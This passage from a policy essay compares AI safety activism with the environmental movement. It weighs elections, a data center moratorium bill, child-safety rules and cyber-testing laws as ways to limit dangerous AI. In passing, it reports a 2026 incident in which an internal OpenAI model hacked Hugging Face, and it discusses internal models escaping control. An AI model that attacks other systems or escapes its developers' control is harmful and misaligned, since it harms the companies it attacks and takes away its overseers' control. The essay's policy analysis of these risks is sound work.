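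The more serious objection is that elections can tie a cause to one party. In his advice to activists for AI Impacts, Heninger says the most important lesson of environmentalism is to make allies in both parties, and to keep trying after one of them seems lost. He also warns against mission creep, or gradually adopting an ally's other goals. Each extra position drives away some people who agreed on the original one. He recommends a narrow agenda but thinks AI safety should recruit as widely as it can, including people culturally very different from those now in the field.

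Newsweek's ratings, which run from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), show how hard it would be to combine this advice with Sherman's. The averages for the two parties in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Data centers bring out the most people, and they also divide the parties most, at least in Washington.

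An organizer who followed Heninger would support candidates from either party who favored safety rules and leave data centers to local groups, since local politics is less partisan. McCoy could fairly reply that this would leave out the angriest voters. The two camps already backed rival candidates in a North Carolina primary in March. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

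### Why smog was an easier cause

People could see and smell smog, and instruments could measure it. The same remedy could also serve people with different priorities. A limit on smoke from a steel mill protected both the lungs of people living nearby and the forests downwind, so neighbors and hikers could campaign together without agreeing on which mattered more.

Second Thoughts argues that the problems with AI also have a single source. More capable AI makes job losses, misinformation and loss of control all more likely, just as greenhouse gases cause both heat waves and rising seas. Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would help with all three.

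This is true, but governments and companies can satisfy most of the complaints without slowing anything. A company can pay for its own electricity and make its data center quiet. Even mass unemployment might not lead voters to demand the right remedy. Leicht told ChinaTalk that if unemployment reached 10 percent, people would want to stop employers from using AI. Companies could obey such a rule and keep building more powerful systems for themselves.

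AI is easier to regulate than pollution in some ways. Billions of people produce greenhouse gases, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and many of their own researchers admit the danger. But the benefits of AI make restraint harder to argue for. A climate campaigner points out in *Notes from the other existential risk* that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people claim AI will.

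### A data center moratorium, step by step

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes it as a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity. Legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratoriums of their own, but Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* notes that Sanders was one of the few to justify one on AI safety grounds.

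The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to regulate AI and the data centers. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the gains from AI. They would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs, have local consent, and do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. In the meantime, the United States would ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

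For this to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, several things would have to happen in turn.

1. The companies run short of computing power. Existing data centers would keep running, so a company could take chips away from its customers and use them to train its next model. The shortage would come slowly.
2. They fail to find it abroad. OpenAI announced a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates in 2025. The export ban would block most new American chips, but not those already overseas or those that other countries learn to make.
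3. Other countries slow down too, above all China. This would probably take a treaty, which the bill doesn't provide.
4. Researchers and governments use the time to make AI safer.
5. Congress ends the moratorium only after passing rules that deal with the danger. The bill would require approval of products "before those products are released", which leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

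Leicht thinks the plan would fail at the second and third steps and leave the world worse off, because money, chips and researchers would move to places where voters have less say. He says any cut in emissions helps with climate change, but half of a good plan for AI could be harmful. He may be too confident about this, since moving an industry that large would itself delay the companies by years. Still, his argument means a campaigner can't count a national moratorium as partial progress toward an international one.

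Capture would do its damage at the last step. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a pause to give states and towns time to write rules protecting residents. This aim is reasonable, but a group that won those rules might be content to let construction resume.

The best argument for the bill is that it would give its supporters something to trade. The companies badly want to build, and under the bill they could not do so until a new law passed. Safety advocates could ask for outside inspection of unreleased models in return. But they would be bargaining alongside unions, environmentalists and people worried about their household bills, and the industry might find it cheaper to satisfy those groups.

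The bill also has little chance of becoming law soon. Moderate Democrats attacked it within hours, and President Trump loudly supports data centers. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". A defeat could itself do harm, as Heninger thinks the failed energy tax of 1993 did.

### A child-safety law

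A law to protect children from chatbots would have a better chance. Attorneys general from 44 states endorsed a 2024 bill for a commission on how to prevent people from using AI to exploit children, and the White House put child protection first in its plan for AI. Suppose Congress required companies to test chatbots for harm to minors before releasing them, and let parents sue companies that didn't.

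Such a law might save lives, but it would have almost no direct effect on the risk of losing control, because it would cover only what companies sell to the public. Leicht points out that the most frightening cases involve models that companies keep for internal use, which could escape their control or be stolen. He cites a 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Strict rules for released products could also encourage companies to do more of their work in private.

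The indirect effect could be larger. The government would have to hire people who can test AI models, and Congress would have accepted that someone outside the company should check the models. A later law could have the same inspectors test models before a company uses them internally. Air pollution law grew in roughly this way, from the weak act of 1963 to the strong one of 1970.

A single clause in the child-safety bill could start this earlier by letting the inspectors examine unreleased models. Parents would lose nothing, but companies would fight the clause hard, and parents would have little reason to risk the rest of the bill for it. Safety advocates would need to convince their allies of its importance well before negotiations began.

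### Time, money and the missing measure

Campaigners against pollution had years to learn from their early failures. British abolitionists, whom some AI protesters admire, needed two decades to end the slave trade after forming their committee in 1787. Many people in AI safety think they have much less time, which favors tactics that take months over those that take a generation.

AI safety advocates can't just wait for a disaster to speed things up. *Notes from the other existential risk* borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. Climate campaigners had floods and proposals for years before they had much of a movement. After the Hugging Face hack, people argued over whether it counted as a crisis, some pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for a test, and news coverage shifted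 to other stories. This is a good reason to start organizing before the next incident.

Money may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, far more than the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Tech Oversight, which clearly counts differently, estimates $60 million for ads about AI and holding technology companies to account. Public anger can evidently attract money, but parties spend it on whichever issues win votes, and so far that has meant electricity bills.

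The lack of an agreed measure of success is harder to overcome. Leicht compares AI with road safety. Because everyone could count road deaths, campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without anyone accusing them of abandoning the cause. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI that way, because a year without a catastrophe would look the same even if the danger had doubled.

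Choosing a number anyway has its own risks. The climate movement set a target of 1.5°C of warming, which many people took as the point where disaster would suddenly begin. When 2024 exceeded it, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. It may be better to count things that governments can check, such as how many companies let outsiders test a model before using it internally. Leicht's preferred plan would produce counts like this. It starts with safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then adds independent audits, and only then regulates the problems the auditors find. He doubts that such modest demands could excite a crowd. He is probably right about reporting rules, but outside inspection is easier to explain because people already expect it of restaurants and elevators.

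### How well each move transfers

A move transfers well if it would both bring in new people and make limits on dangerous AI more likely. The moves below are roughly ranked by that test.

| Rank | Move | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching before demanding | Demands can change as AI does |
| 2 | Outside sponsors and messengers | They add trust, if they pay their own way |
| 3 | Local hosts | Good for discussion, but local victories may only move the problem |
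| 4 | Following up at elections | Strong pressure, but the most popular issue divides the parties |
| 5 | Schools and parents | Parents could help now, pupils only after years |
| 6 | Leading with harm people already feel | The biggest crowds, but usually the wrong remedy |

The top two places on the list are fairly secure, because teaching and outside sponsors address objections that Leicht raises. The order in the middle is more of a guess. For example, an organizer who found good candidates in both parties would have reason to rank elections higher.

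Leading with felt harm comes last here, even though it probably did more than anything else to make pollution a mass cause and would surely bring out the most people today. It worked in 1970 because the remedy for the harm people felt was also the remedy the movement wanted. AI campaigners who start with electricity bills will then have to persuade those supporters to care about AI safety.

They could instead choose a harm whose remedy would also help keep AI under control. Cyberattacks are one candidate, since the public already ranks them fairly high among its worries about AI. A law could require companies to test how well a model can hack, and to guard it against theft, before using it even internally. This would protect people's bank accounts and also make it harder for a model to escape control. Leicht thinks cyberattacks still feel too abstract to move voters, though an attack that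 shut down a hospital's computers would make the threat much more concrete to its patients.
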